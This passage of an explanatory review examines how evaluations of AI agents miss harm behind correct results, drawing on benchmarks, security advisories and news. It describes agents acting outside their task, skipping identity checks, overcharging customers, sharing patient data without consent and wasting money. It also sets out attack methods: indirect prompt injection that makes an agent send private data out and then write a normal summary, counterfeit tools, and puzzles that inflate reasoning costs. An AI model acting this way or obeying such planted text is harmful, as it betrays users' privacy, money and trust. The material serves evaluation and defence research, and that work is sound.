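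In one of the runs, a customer asked Claude to find and cancel duplicate flight bookings, and it cancelled the right two. AgentPex flagged Claude for combining text and tool calls in the same message, for using overly polite or subjective phrases, such as a remark that the new itinerary made more sense, and for not looking up the bookings again afterwards. Looking them up again would have been sensible, but AgentPex derived that requirement from its own prediction of how the task should go.

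### The same tasks in a less orderly world

A benchmark with few temptations may also undercount violations. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Roy Dipta, 2026) tested this in September by adding hazards to 618 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps such as email and payments. In some cases, someone other than the user asks the agent to change the task, or a record contains an unrelated instruction. In others, the agent reads a request to change something in an app that the task does not involve, or a tool fails without showing whether the action went through.

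For every run, they used AppWorld's unmodified test to determine whether the agent had succeeded. They then used a second program to check the final databases, tool-call records and the agent's messages for seven kinds of failure. This program correctly classified all 21 control runs with known faults, and two LLM judges agreed with at least 95% of its decisions.

Across 16 models, the average success rate fell from 69.5% to 31.3% when all the hazards were present. The share of runs with an irreversible effect outside the task rose from 1.5% to 20.0%, and the share in which the agent tried to change something in an app outside the task rose from 0.5% to 17.9%. A low rate of violations in a test without these hazards is therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow the rules when it reads other people's messages.

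These rates include failed runs, so they are not shares of successes. An ordinary outcome test can catch many of the violations because they also change the final state. But for the failing tool, the averages give a minimum for how often the test misses a violation. When that was the only hazard, agents succeeded in 56.6% of runs and mishandled the failure in 49.7%. These add up to 106.3%, so agents did both in at least 6.3% of runs, which is about 11% of the successful runs.

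Agents usually mishandled a failure by repeating the action without checking whether the first attempt had worked. In 51% of these cases the app refused the repeat, in 4% the repeat changed nothing, and in 41% the action took effect twice. The outcome test is most likely to catch actions that took effect twice, so the mishandled failures it misses are probably mostly harmless. But they are harmless only because of how the app handles repeats. An agent with the same habit could pay a bill twice in an app that accepts duplicates.

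### What the rates measure

The strict gate makes the corrupt share depend on the number of rules as well as on the agent. GPT-5 passed each of the six checks in at least 83% of its retail runs, and most of them in 97% or more, yet 27% of its successes failed at least one. With a longer rulebook the effect is stronger. AgentPex extracted 68 rules about the agent's messages and 36 about the order of its steps from one airline run. Suppose all 104 applied to every run, and an agent followed each one 99% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that it would break at least one is

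1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴ ≈ 0.65

An evaluator who doubled the number of rules would report a worse result for the same agent. This is one reason the 28% in BABA-Bench and the 80% in CXBench are not directly comparable.

A more serious objection is that the gate treats every violation as equally bad. When Kimi told a customer that the cheapest tickets cannot be changed, without mentioning that an upgrade was possible, the run counted as corrupt. So did the run in which Mistral charged a customer three times the agreed amount. Cao and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest weighting violations by risk. The judge in CXBench already labels each fault as critical, major or minor, but a single minor fault still fails the run.

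There is a case for strictness. A bank can't make up for a missing legal notice by being unusually helpful, and if an evaluator averages the checks, good marks for manners may outweigh a serious breach. AgentPex shows that this can happen. It gives each category of rule a score out of 100 and combines them as

*S* = min(lowest critical score, weighted average of all scores)

Rules about the content and style of messages always count as critical, while rules about the order of steps, such as checking a customer's identity before changing an account, fall into a less important category. In the run with the duplicate bookings, the remarks about style alone limited the total to 85. Of the three models, o4-mini had the highest average total, 62.9, and Claude the lowest, 57.6. But o4-mini was also the only model that changed accounts without the required identity check, which it did seven times.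 Weighting the rules helps only if the weights reflect the harm that breaking each rule could cause, but these weights depend on the type of rule.

AgentPex can also count one act twice, since its language model may extract the same instruction as a rule about messages and as a rule about steps. Sharma and colleagues warn that this double counting lowers the total score. It does not affect the figure of 48 out of 58, which counts runs with at least one violation. Sharma and colleagues also expect that companies using such tools on every run would soon ignore the alerts unless the alerts were ranked by severity.

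**The benchmark creates some violations.** In one airline task, a simulated customer with a family emergency asked GPT-5 to cancel a ticket that the policy did not allow it to cancel. GPT-5 refused, found another flight and asked her to confirm it. She agreed, but the simulation ended with her reply, before GPT-5 could book the flight. The judge marked it down for not making the promised booking. If it had made the booking, the benchmark would have failed the run because the expected database contained no new reservation. Cao and colleagues call this arguably the best service in the set, although GPT-5 had also tried to transfer the customer to a colleague against her wishes.

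They found the same pattern in another GPT-5 run and attribute four of Mistral's apparent broken promises to the way the simulation ends. A task's expected answer can also be faulty. Kirgis and colleagues found faults in half of the τ-bench airline tasks, and an agent can pass some airline tasks only by breaking a rule. One of Mistral's corrupt successes may be an example, since the model changed a flight's destination against the policy and still ended with the expected database. Such faults make the airline shares less certain but do not explain the equally high shares in retail. BABA-Bench largely avoids this problem because every case can be completed within the rules.

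### Violations that hurt someone

An evaluator who cares about safety needs to know what the violations did, or could have done, to people. The cases in the table all come from these studies, and nearly all of them would get the same score under a strict gate.

| What the agent did | Reported by | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted $69 for an upgrade, then charged $209 | Cao and colleagues | The customer, who had agreed to a third of the price |
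| Gave a patient's details to a clinic he had not authorised | Vasudevan and colleagues | The patient |
| Gave a departure time of 5 p.m. for a flight at 11 p.m. | Cao and colleagues | The customer, who could wait six hours |
| Told a human colleague that an ordinary customer was a Gold member | Cao and colleagues | The airline, which might pay compensation it did not owe |
| Changed an account without checking who was asking | Sharma and colleagues | The account holder, if the caller was an impostor |
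| Left out the notice about written confirmation | Yu and colleagues | The customer, who might never send it |
| Repeated a failed action without checking, and the app refused it | Lia and Roy Dipta | Nobody, this time |
| Wrote to the customer and called a tool in one message | Sharma and colleagues | Nobody |

The overcharge shows how a correct final state can include a real loss. The customer wanted the upgrade, and the benchmark expected the same charge to the same gift card. But Mistral had quoted a made-up price and gave the real one only after charging the card, so the customer never agreed to pay that much. Comparing databases could not reveal this, because the violation is the mismatch between the charge and the price quoted in an earlier message.

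The missing identity check is harder to classify. In a test, the caller is usually who they claim to be, so skipping the check doesn't change the result. But the rule exists for the rare caller who is lying, and an agent that skips the check for honest customers will probably skip it for a thief too. Severity should therefore depend on what a violation makes possible. By that standard, skipping an identity check is serious even when nobody loses anything, while sending text and a tool call in the same message is minor even if it happens often.

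No single figure gives the share of successes with a harmful violation, but the studies narrow it down for some kinds of harm. On τ-bench, the judge found no case of the three models exposing personal data or confusing one customer's account with another's. The harm there involved wrong information, unauthorised actions and money. On BABA-Bench, by contrast, the agent acted without a permission it needed in 164 of the 921 completed runs (18%). Across all runs, including failed ones, 82% of the missing permissions concerned the patient's consent, and the largest group was 584 exchanges of patient information without it. Since that count includes failed runs, the share of successes with such an exchange could be anything up to 18%.

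Even the lower end of that range would matter to a clinic, because the agents often repeated the same mistake. In 68% of the cases where a model missed a permission, it did so in at least two of its three attempts. An agent that repeats this mistake would expose one patient after another in similar circumstances, and the clinic's records would list each case as completed.

An evaluator could apply the strict gate only to rules that protect people's money, privacy, safety or legal rights, and count other breaches separately in the report. That would have kept most of Claude's 48 flawed runs from looking like safety failures and made o4-mini's seven skipped identity checks easier to notice. Someone who knows the work must still decide which rules the gate should cover, as the expert advocates did when they listed the prohibited actions for BABA-Bench. All of these graders check only what the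 agent itself did and said, so they would miss a forbidden effect caused by a tool's own code.

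## Tools that return the right output and do something else

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending repositories. The case inspired Xu and colleagues' benchmark. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), an advisory from the security firm that found the malicious code, the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word and told users to run a start-up file. On Windows, that file fetched commands from another website and installed a program that collected saved passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and screenshots and sent them to an outside server. Because the commands were on a separate site, the attacker could change them without touching the repository, and someone who read every file in it would not have known what it was going to install.

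The repository gathered about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks these numbers were almost certainly inflated, because 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. Hugging Face has since removed the repository.

Xu and colleagues write that the fake also copied the filter's function, but HiddenLayer describes only decoy code that imitated model training. A user who expected a redacted file would probably have noticed something was wrong.

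A fake email tool discovered in September 2025 sent mail as expected but also secretly copied every message to an outside address. It let agents send mail through Postmark, an email delivery service that had nothing to do with the tool. According to Postmark, the impostor published 15 versions on npm, a public library of JavaScript packages, before adding the copying code. Koi, the security company that found the change, reports that it took a single line and that the tool otherwise worked as before. Koi guessed that about 300 organisations were using the tool and that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were leaking every day. The Hacker News (2025) gives a total of 1,643 downloads, which doesn't show how many people sent mail with it. It also dates the first upload to 15 September, so users had at most two weeks to come to trust the harmless versions.

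Attackers now use the same method on agent skills. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported in August 2026 that attackers had cloned skills and later added code to steal credentials. One family of these skills had 1.7 million downloads.

### How SINGED tests an agent's choice of tool

Xu and colleagues call a program like the email tool a functional counterfeit. In their definition, each task has a request, a fixed set of test inputs, a check of the output and a list of forbidden events. A functional counterfeit returns the same correct output as the harmless programs on every test input, but each time it also causes a forbidden event that those programs never cause.

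In SINGED, an agent receives an ordinary request, such as redacting a document, and finds three programs with similar names and matching descriptions. One is the intended program, one is a harmless alternative from the community, and one is a counterfeit that returns the right output but also does something forbidden. The request doesn't mention safety and no label shows which program is which, but the agent can read all the code before it installs anything. The researchers ran all three programs on the test inputs and used a set only if the outputs matched and only the counterfeit caused a forbidden event.

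In three of the five main tasks (redacting a document, transcribing speech and finding a paper), the counterfeit tool makes an unauthorized network request, which reaches only a test receiver inside the sandbox. In the other two, it writes outside the target folder when extracting an archive and reads an unrelated file when converting a table.

The researchers score the output and the events of the run separately. Let *T* be 1 if the output is correct and *H* be 1 if a forbidden event occurred. A run is a safe success if

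*T* · (1 − *H*) = 1

The gap between the share of correct outputs and the share of safe successes shows how far an output check overstates the agent's performance.

The study contains 7,549 runs with 20 model releases. In the main comparison, each model made 75 attempts across the five tasks, for a total of 1,500 runs. The output was correct in 1,412 runs (94.1%). Agents used the counterfeit in 167 runs, all of which produced a correct output. The safe success rate, which excludes those runs, was therefore 83.0%, about 11 percentage points lower than the rate of correct outputs.

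| Model | Correct outputs, of 75 | Used the counterfeit, of 75 | Used it when listed first, of 25 | Compared all three programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 75 | 22 | 22 | 12% |
| Kimi K3 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 75 | 20 | 17 | 4% |
| MiniMax M3 | 73 | 2 | 2 | 96% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 67 | 23 | 23 | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75 | 0 | 0 | 95% |

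Eight models account for 156 of the 167 cases, and none of the eight compared all three programs in more than 35% of its runs. Seven models, most of them recent releases, never used the counterfeit. Llama 4 Maverick's low count is misleading because the model completed only six tasks and used the counterfeit in four of them.

### Why the first program on the list matters

A tool's position in the list does not indicate whether it is safe, but it had a large effect on whether agents used the counterfeit. Xu and colleagues tested this separately with four models in 180 runs, placing the counterfeit first, second and third equally often. Every output was correct. Agents used the counterfeit in 27 of the 60 runs where it came first and in none of the others. When the researchers repeated the experiment, agents used it in 17 of the 60 runs where it came first, 1 of the 60 where it came second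 and none where it came third.

All 27 failures occurred in the 79 runs in which the agent inspected only one program, and none occurred in the 101 runs in which it compared all three. The agents chose how much to inspect, so this alone does not prove that inspecting only one program caused the failures.

The 45% failure rate with the counterfeit in first place is probably a better guide to real attacks than the 15% average over all positions, because attackers manipulate their position. The fake Privacy Filter, for example, reached the top of the trending list through downloads and likes that were almost certainly fake.

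### What comparison prevents and what it doesn't

In all 27 failures, the agent had opened the file that contained the harmful code and still used the program. Xu and colleagues therefore tested several one-sentence instructions on the same 323 combinations of model and task. Without any of these instructions, agents used the counterfeit 132 times. The count fell to 82 when agents were told to inspect the program they had selected, to 74 when told to judge whether each external action was necessary, to 54 when told to deliberate before choosing, and to 24 when told to compare all the candidates.

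In the simple case, where the harmful code is in the main file and the counterfeit comes first, comparing the three programs reduced failures from 27 of 60 to zero. This supports the idea that stopping early causes many of the failures. Comparison probably works because the programs are nearly identical, so an extra network request stands out.

Telling an agent to deliberate or compare works less well when the harmful code is harder to find. Across runs with either instruction, agents used the counterfeit in 21% of cases when the harmful code was in the main file, 25% when it was in a file that the main file loaded, and 29% when it was one file further away. In a separate test that mixed all three depths, comparison reduced failures from 34 to 9 of 216. When the researchers forced the agent to inspect every local file the program could load, it failed in one of 132 runs. The instruction's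 effect also depends on the model. MiniMax M2.5 used the counterfeit in 17 of 18 runs whether it was told to deliberate or compare, whereas its successor, M3, never used it when told to compare.

**New kinds of harm.** In two further tasks, the forbidden effects were changing a file's metadata and starting an unnecessary process. One group of six models failed about as often with deliberation (26 of 60 runs) as with comparison (25 of 60). Perhaps the agents noticed these effects but saw nothing wrong with them, since a thumbnail program may have good reasons to start another process. Six current models failed only once in 120 runs on the same two tasks, even when the harmful code was two files deep.

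**Real packages.** The same six current models did much worse when Xu and colleagues used real software. The researchers took nine public packages for reading or displaying common file formats and added a harmless test request to one in each set of three. The models used the altered package in 62 of 324 runs (19%), compared with 2 of 450 runs for the counterfeit in the main comparison. They failed in 36 of 162 runs without the comparison instruction and 26 of 162 with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Real packages differ from one another in many ways, so an added line is probably harder to notice than in the matched programs.

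Xu and colleagues also offered the seven models with perfect records only one program. When it was harmless, the models used it in all 175 runs. When it was the counterfeit, they used it in 55 of 175, ranging from 3 of 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 14 of 25 for Kimi K3. This suggests the models could often tell that something was wrong, but much less reliably than their perfect records suggested. Xu and colleagues therefore go a little too far in concluding that the perfect records reflected the availability of safe alternatives and not an ability to reject counterfeits.

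This test resembles many real situations because a company often gives its agent only one tool for each job. Postmark had not published its own version of the email tool on npm, so developers could not have found an official one there.

These rates do not measure how often agents encounter counterfeits in ordinary use. The benchmark also lets the agent read all the code, which an agent could not do with a tool that runs on a vendor's server.

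### When the tool is honest but the page is not

Data can also leave through a tool that works as its maker intended, which Lan and colleagues call silent egress. A user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The system fetches the page's title, description and text, and adds them to the context that holds the user's request and any private information the agent has. The page contains instructions hidden by an attacker, which the model can't reliably tell from the user's. The agent follows the hidden instructions and uses its web-request tool to send the private information to the attacker, then writes a normal summary.

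Most of the attacks worked, and where the attacker hid the instructions on the page made little difference. A simple attack that sent all the data at once succeeded in about 99% of runs. Attacks that sent the data in pieces succeeded in about 77%, but a filter that inspects one request at a time is less likely to recognise data sent this way.

The researchers tested defences against the simple attack, with 30 runs for each.

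| Defence | Runs in which data left, of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 30 |
| A warning in the agent's instructions not to obey web content | 20 |
| Markers around web content | 30 |
| Both the warning and the markers | 17 |
| A list of approved destinations | 0 |
| Blocking of suspicious addresses | 0 |
| A filter for words associated with secrets | 0 |
| A filter for random-looking data | 0 |

The warning and the markers work only if the model acts on them, whereas the other defences block a request regardless of why the model made it. The clearest result came from the list of approved destinations, which blocked the agent's attempt to send the data in all 30 runs. But the researchers deliberately used an address that was clearly not on the list, and they acknowledge that an attacker could send data through a legitimate site. A short list is also impractical for an agent that has to read pages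 all over the web.

The results for the two filters are harder to explain. The filters block a request after the model has written it, so they shouldn't affect how often the model tries. Yet attempts fell from 100% of runs to 23% with the word filter and to none with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the model avoided random-looking data because of the monitoring, but they describe no way for information about the monitoring to have reached the model. The two zeros reported for the filters are therefore weak evidence that the filters work.

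### Do newer models still fall for it?

Lan and colleagues used a small model with 7 billion parameters, and attacks succeed far less often against the strongest models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people to mislead agents built on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and concealed it in its final answer. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The participants could see the conversation and knew which action to aim for, so most real attackers would do worse on any single attempt, but they could try many times. Even against Claude Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of 37 scenarios.

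The competition also suggests that harmless-looking answers may be less common than in Lan and colleagues' experiment, where 95% of successful attacks produced one. When Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, its answer passed the remaining checks about 53% of the time, compared with 24% for Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the checks covered more than concealment, so the share of answers that hid the attack could be higher.

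*FrontierBreach*, a test by PromptArmor, which sells protection against such attacks, covers newer models on long office tasks. Attacks succeeded in 2.4% of cases against Gemini 4 Carbon, 7.6% against GPT-6 Astra, 10.0% against Claude Fable 5.2 and 91.4% against Grok 4.5. The test counts successful attacks whether or not the answer reveals them, but the large differences between models are still informative. Even a low rate can be a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of pages a day.

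Deployed assistants have the same weakness. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes how a researcher got Grok to send users' chats and other personal data to an outside address when it summarised a web page. Grok's developer had known about the flaw since June, but Grok was still leaking data when the report appeared in August.

### Which record would have caught each case

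An evaluator could record which servers a run contacted, which files it opened or changed, or the exact code it executed. The table shows which of these records would have revealed the harm. The entries for code apply only if the evaluator has a trusted version to compare it with.

| Case | Network destinations | File access | Identity of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | Yes, it contacted unknown servers | Yes, it read saved passwords and wallets | Yes, it was not OpenAI's code |
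| Fake email tool | Probably not | No | Yes, the harmful version differed from the earlier ones |
| SINGED: redaction, transcription, finding a paper | Yes | No | Yes |
| SINGED: archive extraction, table conversion | No | Yes | Yes |
| SINGED: metadata change | No | Yes, if it covers metadata | Yes |
| SINGED: unnecessary process | No | No, it takes a record of processes | Yes |
| Silent egress | Yes | No | No, the agent and its tools were genuine |

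Network destinations are the most useful record for detecting data theft, but they would probably not have exposed the email tool. The tool added a hidden recipient to messages it was supposed to send through Postmark, so it connected to the expected server. Koi advises users to check their email logs for the extra recipient. When a tool sends messages or shares documents, an evaluator therefore needs to record the recipients as well as the server.

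Checking a tool's code identity works in every case with a counterfeit, but it doesn't help when a genuine tool follows bad instructions. It also requires someone to know which version is safe, because a digital fingerprint shows whether a program has changed, not whether it was originally harmless. In SINGED, the agent's log would often help with this, because the agents that failed in the simple case had opened the harmful file, and a reviewer could find the extra request in the text they had read.

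A fingerprint must also cover anything a program fetches while it runs. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) describes a harmless test skill made by the security firm AIR. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and, according to AIR, reached 26,000 agents. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) explains that the skill told agents to fetch further instructions from a link, and that AIR replaced the linked content after the review. The installed file stayed the same, so its fingerprint would not have changed. The fake Privacy Filter also fetched its commands from elsewhere.

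A record of which code ran is still useful after someone discovers a counterfeit. The developer of the fake email tool deleted it from npm, but this did not remove it from the machines that already had it. An operator who had recorded the version used in each run could find out which emails had leaked and warn the people who sent them.

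## Cost and delay behind a correct answer

Well before language models could use tools, researchers knew how to make neural networks waste energy with "sponge" examples, which are inputs that soak up computation. Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) explain in *OVERTHINK* that these early attacks did not keep the output correct. Similar attacks on models that can stop computing early made them less accurate as well as slower. Later attacks on chatbots produced long, rambling replies that a user would notice at once. Checking the output could therefore catch many of these attacks.

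Reasoning models and agents made the waste easier to hide. The number of reasoning tokens a model writes depends on what it reads, so two identical answers can differ greatly in cost, and OpenAI and Anthropic do not show these tokens to users. An agent adds to the cost by calling tools and rereading a growing history before each step. According to *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), coding agents use about 1,200 times as many tokens as a chat about code.

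The user may not learn about the extra tokens from a bill either, because on a free or fixed-price service the company that runs the application pays for them.

### Extra reasoning with the same answer

Kumar and colleagues call their attack OverThink. The attacker adds a long puzzle, with a reason to solve it, to something the model will read to answer a question, such as a web page or a file in a code repository. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual.

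The attack is a constrained maximisation. Let *q* be the user's question, *z*₀ the original page and *z* an altered version. Let *R* be the number of reasoning tokens and *y* the answer. The attacker looks for the *z* that

maximises E[*R*(*q*, *z*)] subject to *y*(*q*, *z*) ≈ *y*(*q*, *z*₀)

where E is the average over repeated runs, since a model doesn't use the same number of tokens each time. Sponge attacks maximised computation without the constraint. The constraint excludes altered pages that change the answer, which are the ones an output check would catch.

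In one example, a user asks in what year the first human landed on Mars, and the model consults an encyclopedia article. It normally writes 384 reasoning tokens before replying that nobody has. With a puzzle added to the article, it writes 10,624 and gives the same reply. At $10 per million output tokens, the price Kumar and colleagues give for GPT-5, the reasoning costs

384 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.0038

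10,624 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.1062

The attack adds about ten cents to the cost of one question. A service that answered a million such questions would pay $106,240 for the reasoning instead of $3,840. If Claude Fable 5 used the same numbers of tokens, at the paper's price of $50 per million tokens, the service would pay $531,200 instead of $19,200.

This general version of the attack works on any page. A version tailored to the article took 5,888 tokens and is harder to remove without losing information the model needs.

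Kumar and colleagues tested the general version on nine models. The largest increases were on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and ranged from 13-fold for a Mistral model to 46-fold for OpenAI's o1. These factors partly reflect how easy the questions are. The attack added about 6,400 to 7,300 reasoning tokens to o1's answers on every set of questions, but o1 normally needed only 160 tokens on SQuAD, compared with 1,300 on murder mysteries, where the increase was sixfold.

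Accuracy on SQuAD changed by at most one percentage point for eight of the nine models, but Grok's fell from 100% to 90%. Accuracy changed more on the harder tasks, in both directions. Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, while o1 rose from 56% to 64% on a task about assigning people to teams. Each of these tasks had about 50 questions, so chance probably explains some of the changes.

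Coding agents were also vulnerable. Kumar and colleagues placed puzzles in skills, code and README files (a software project's introductory notes). All the programs the agents wrote still passed their tests. The table shows the results for altered skills, which caused the largest increase in reasoning for all three agents.

| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens | Increase | Output tokens | Increase |
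|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 → 795 | 4.3 times | 2,657 → 9,929 | 3.7 times |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 → 622 | 2.8 times | 2,495 → 10,545 | 4.2 times |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 → 9,175 | 12.7 times | 182 → 389 | 2.1 times |

Codex and Claude Code wrote additional files to solve the puzzle, so most of their extra tokens were not reasoning tokens. An operator who counted only reasoning tokens would have missed most of the increase. Comparing the full project folder before and after the run would have revealed any files the agent left behind.

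Newer models did not resist the attack better. Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

### Why a limit on each reply is not enough

OverThink mainly lengthens a single reply, so capping the length of a reply also limits the damage. The tool servers that Zhou and colleagues altered get around such a cap by spreading the waste over many calls.

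A cap of *M* tokens per call still allows *n* × *M* tokens over *n* calls. Zhou and colleagues set *M* at 16,384, so six calls could produce 98,304 tokens. One model, Seed-32B, averaged 90,298 tokens per query on one benchmark without ever exceeding the limit on a single call. If the operator also sets a budget *B* for the whole run, the most the agent can write is

min(*n* × *M*, *B*)

and extra calls no longer raise the total above *B*. In the most extreme case, where Mistral Large wrote 658 times its usual 87 tokens, a budget of 5,000 would have held the increase to about 57 times.

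In tests, token budgets for whole runs and limits on the number of tool calls both reduced the maximum cost, but the attack still worked in most cases and tended to use up whatever the limit allowed. A budget therefore reduces the victim's costs but does not reveal the attack.

The study covered six models and 464 queries from two benchmarks. The drop in success was smallest for Llama 3.3 on one benchmark, where it normally completed 98.1% of its tasks and, under attack, completed 96.2% while also making the long series of calls. In the other 11 combinations of model and benchmark, the drop was between 5.5 and 19.1 percentage points. These figures may overstate how many correct answers were lost, because a run in which the model answered correctly without making the long series of calls also counts as a failed attack.

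Llama 3.3 had the largest increase in energy use, from 5.63 to 3,159 watt-hours on the first benchmark. An ordinary workload on the same machine also ran 35% to 66% more slowly, depending on the model and benchmark. Other people running such a workload would still get correct answers but could not see that someone else's tool had caused the delay.

Zhou and colleagues used a simulator in which each query needed one tool and the tool's replies were fixed. Normal queries were also very short, which helps explain why the factors are so large.

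### The same attack in a complete agent

*Clawdrain* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar attack on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people extend with skills. The malicious skill presents the extra steps as a check that the data provider requires, then returns the ordinary data. The table compares an ordinary request with the most demanding version of the skill.

| Model | Input tokens | Cost per request | Correct result under attack |
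|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | $0.019 → $0.286 | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | $0.008 → $0.023 | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | $0.187 → $1.011 | No |

Across all versions of the skill, input rose by a factor of 2.74 to 16.40. This is far below the factor of 658 from Zhou and colleagues, partly because they counted what the model wrote, whereas these figures measure what it read. A real agent also reads thousands of tokens of instructions and tool descriptions even for a simple request, so an attack has to add much more text to multiply the total by the same factor.

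Under the most demanding version, Gemini read 218,697 tokens but wrote only 1,273. The agents found that they could write a short script to generate the text the skill demanded, which saved output. They still had to reread their instructions and history before every step. If an agent starts with *S* tokens and each call adds *a* more, the total it reads over *n* calls is

*n* × *S* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2

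An agent that starts with 13,000 tokens of context reads at least 130,000 tokens over ten calls, even if it writes almost nothing. A budget that counts only output tokens would miss most of this cost.

The dollar figures are upper bounds because Dong and colleagues priced all input at list rates, though about 91% of Gemini's input under attack was cached text, which usually costs less. The ordinary requests used for comparison were also similar tasks rather than the same task without the skill. In a pair of runs that matched more closely, Gemini's token use rose 8.9-fold.

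Under the most demanding version, Claude used five times its normal input and still did not return the expected result. An output check would record this as an ordinary failure, although the user had paid over a dollar for it.

Whether the user notices the extra work depends on the interface. A chat window may show every tool call, while a terminal may show only short progress messages, which the skill's author can influence. A scheduled run may show nothing until someone reads the usage records. In the closely matched pair, the attack added nine model calls and 56 seconds to Gemini's run. An attentive user might notice the delay but could easily mistake it for a slow connection.

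### When the delay is the harm

A robot that makes the right decision too late can hit something, whereas a slow answer from a chatbot is usually just a nuisance. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) studied this problem in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*, testing models that recommend a driving action from a camera image. An attacker places a sign in the camera's view with text that leads the model into a long chain of reasoning. The attack requires no access to the robot's software.

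The researchers tested four such signs on 3,000 road images with three open models. Every sign slowed every model on average, by a factor of 1.15 to 6.96. The largest slowdown was on Gemma 3, which they had also used to develop the signs. They then placed a printed sign about two metres from the camera of a small robotic vehicle in an office, and the models took 2.03 to 4.74 times as long as without the sign.

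Unrelated text had almost no effect, so not every billboard would slow a robot this way. In one example, a model took 8.2 seconds to decide when the image contained unrelated text and 47.7 seconds when it contained one of the signs. A delivery robot moving at one metre per second would travel almost 40 metres further before it received the decision.

The robotic vehicle did not move during the test, so the study did not measure any collisions or near misses. A car could not rely on a model that normally takes 8.2 seconds to respond. The results are more relevant to slow robots and to vehicles in which a faster system steers while the model plans ahead.

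Han and colleagues measured delay without requiring the decision to stay the same. In the same example, an earlier version of the sign led the model to recommend swerving, while unrelated text led it to recommend continuing through the intersection. An evaluator who checked the decisions would catch that change. To catch a correct decision that arrives late, the evaluator also has to test whether it meets the deadline.

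### Overspending without an attacker

Agents also run up large bills when nobody is attacking them. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) retells a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google's security consultants. A financial company had assigned an agent to correct anomalies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty value, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the problem and made over 15,000 paid calls in less than an hour, running up a bill of about $50,000 and disrupting live transactions. A person who checked spending once a day would have found out much too late.

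*AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent asked to scan a network run by hobbyists. It rented five large servers from Amazon for a job that a server costing $5 to $10 a month could have done. The bill reached $6,531 in 24 hours, and Amazon later reduced it to $1,894. A token budget would not have prevented the bill, because the money was spent on servers.

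Some companies set budgets that do not limit spending. Branden Jenkins, who runs the billing company Maxio, told Fortune about an agent that wasted $1,000 in tokens over a weekend, which he called "pretty annoying" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *This CEO caught his AI agent wasting $1,000 in tokens*). *The token wallet that refilled itself* (Churchill, 2026) adds that Jenkins had set the agent's account to charge another $1,000 to a card whenever the balance ran out.

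Waste can also happen while an agent makes normal progress. Relux Works' *Why Codex burns a weekly limit in a day* examines a mode in which OpenAI's coding agent keeps working until it reaches a goal. While the agent waits for something, it checks on it repeatedly, and each check makes the model reread hundreds of thousands of tokens. Of the 3,808 sessions in Relux Works' archive, the 52 that used this mode accounted for half of all input tokens. If the agent finishes the job, the result will look the same as if it had waited without the repeated checks.

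Token use is harder to track when an agent delegates work to other agents. *One turn of our Claude Code agent used 3.57 billion tokens*, by a developer who writes as rulestack, reports that a single prompt ran for 23 hours. Agents started by the main agent used 2.34 billion of those tokens, so a token budget for the main agent alone would have missed about two-thirds of the total.

Most of these accounts come from news stories and company blogs, and they do not show how common such bills are. Not all of them involve a correct result, since the accounting agent clearly failed. They still show that an operator needs to limit cost even if every tool is trustworthy.

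### What the defences catch and what they would stop

**Filters.** Kumar and colleagues tried three filters for malicious prompts, and none flagged the altered pages, because a puzzle contains no banned content. Zhou and colleagues had similar results with a filter that flags text to which a language model assigns low probability, because the messages from their malicious servers scored within the range of ordinary tool descriptions. They also asked the model to check its own behaviour and had two safety models read the whole run. Each of these checks flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, although they often flagged versions of OverThink. Filters of this kind would rarely block legitimate tasks that need a lot of work, but only because they don't measure effort.

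Changing the page before the model reads it has more effect. When a second model removed text that seemed irrelevant, the tailored version of OverThink no longer increased reasoning, but accuracy fell to 30%, from 60% without an attack. The general version still caused about six times the normal reasoning, and accuracy fell to zero. Paraphrasing worked better. Under the general version, reasoning dropped to half its normal level and accuracy was 50%. Under the tailored version, reasoning was 1.5 times normal and accuracy was 40%. Kumar and colleagues call the defences they tested largely ineffective, which seems too harsh for paraphrasing, although it still left accuracy below 60%. Every percentage is a multiple of ten, so the sample was probably very small. Paraphrasing is a poor choice for code, contracts and other texts where exact wording matters.

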